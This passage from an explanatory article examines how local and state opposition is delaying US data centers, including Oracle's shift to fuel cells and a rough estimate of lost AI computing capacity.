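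Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and proposed fuel cells instead. The fuel cells would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, compared with nearly 500 under the limits requested for the turbines. They would also need gas, but in March the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the route.

Oracle told investors on 10 June that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the campus to get its first power in 2029. They mainly blame the missing pipeline, though opponents slowed each step. Opposition doesn't explain the whole two-year gap, because a less contested project would still have needed the pipeline.

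Investors in equipment makers such as Vertiv also worry about cancellations. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that a project blocked at a county hearing usually hasn't ordered any equipment. If a buyer cancels an order, the manufacturer can sell the slot to the next buyer in a queue three to four years long.

### The effect on AI computing capacity

None of these trackers or analysts estimates how much opposition has slowed AI progress, but the figures above allow a rough calculation. If the United States adds about 12 GW of data center capacity a year, permanently losing 4.7 GW would equal about five months of growth. If developers rebuilt two-thirds of it elsewhere, the loss would be less than two months of growth. Either loss would be spread over the years when the canceled sites would have opened.

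Even this may overstate the effect on AI. If companies cannot get enough chips, the chips meant for a canceled building can go into another one, and total computing capacity does not change. More efficient software and hardware also let companies do more with the buildings they have. Losing a site matters more if chips are ready but no other building has room for them, or if a training job needs a very large number of chips in one place.

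The stable forecast for 2026 is weak evidence about later years. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, and they expect most early-stage projects to be delivered in 2028 or later. Officials who reject a rezoning in 2026 are therefore mostly blocking capacity that would have opened around the end of the decade.

State action could also have a much larger effect than local refusals. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed moratoriums because they mostly covered places with few projects. Maine, for example, had less than 5 MW planned. Since then, New York has paused state permits for large data centers, and Texas has paused new grid connections during an audit. Credible connection requests in Texas total about ten times the capacity that Heatmap counted as canceled nationwide in 2025. A short audit may delay those projects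 by only a few months, but the industry could lose more capacity to a long pause in Texas than to all the local refusals so far.
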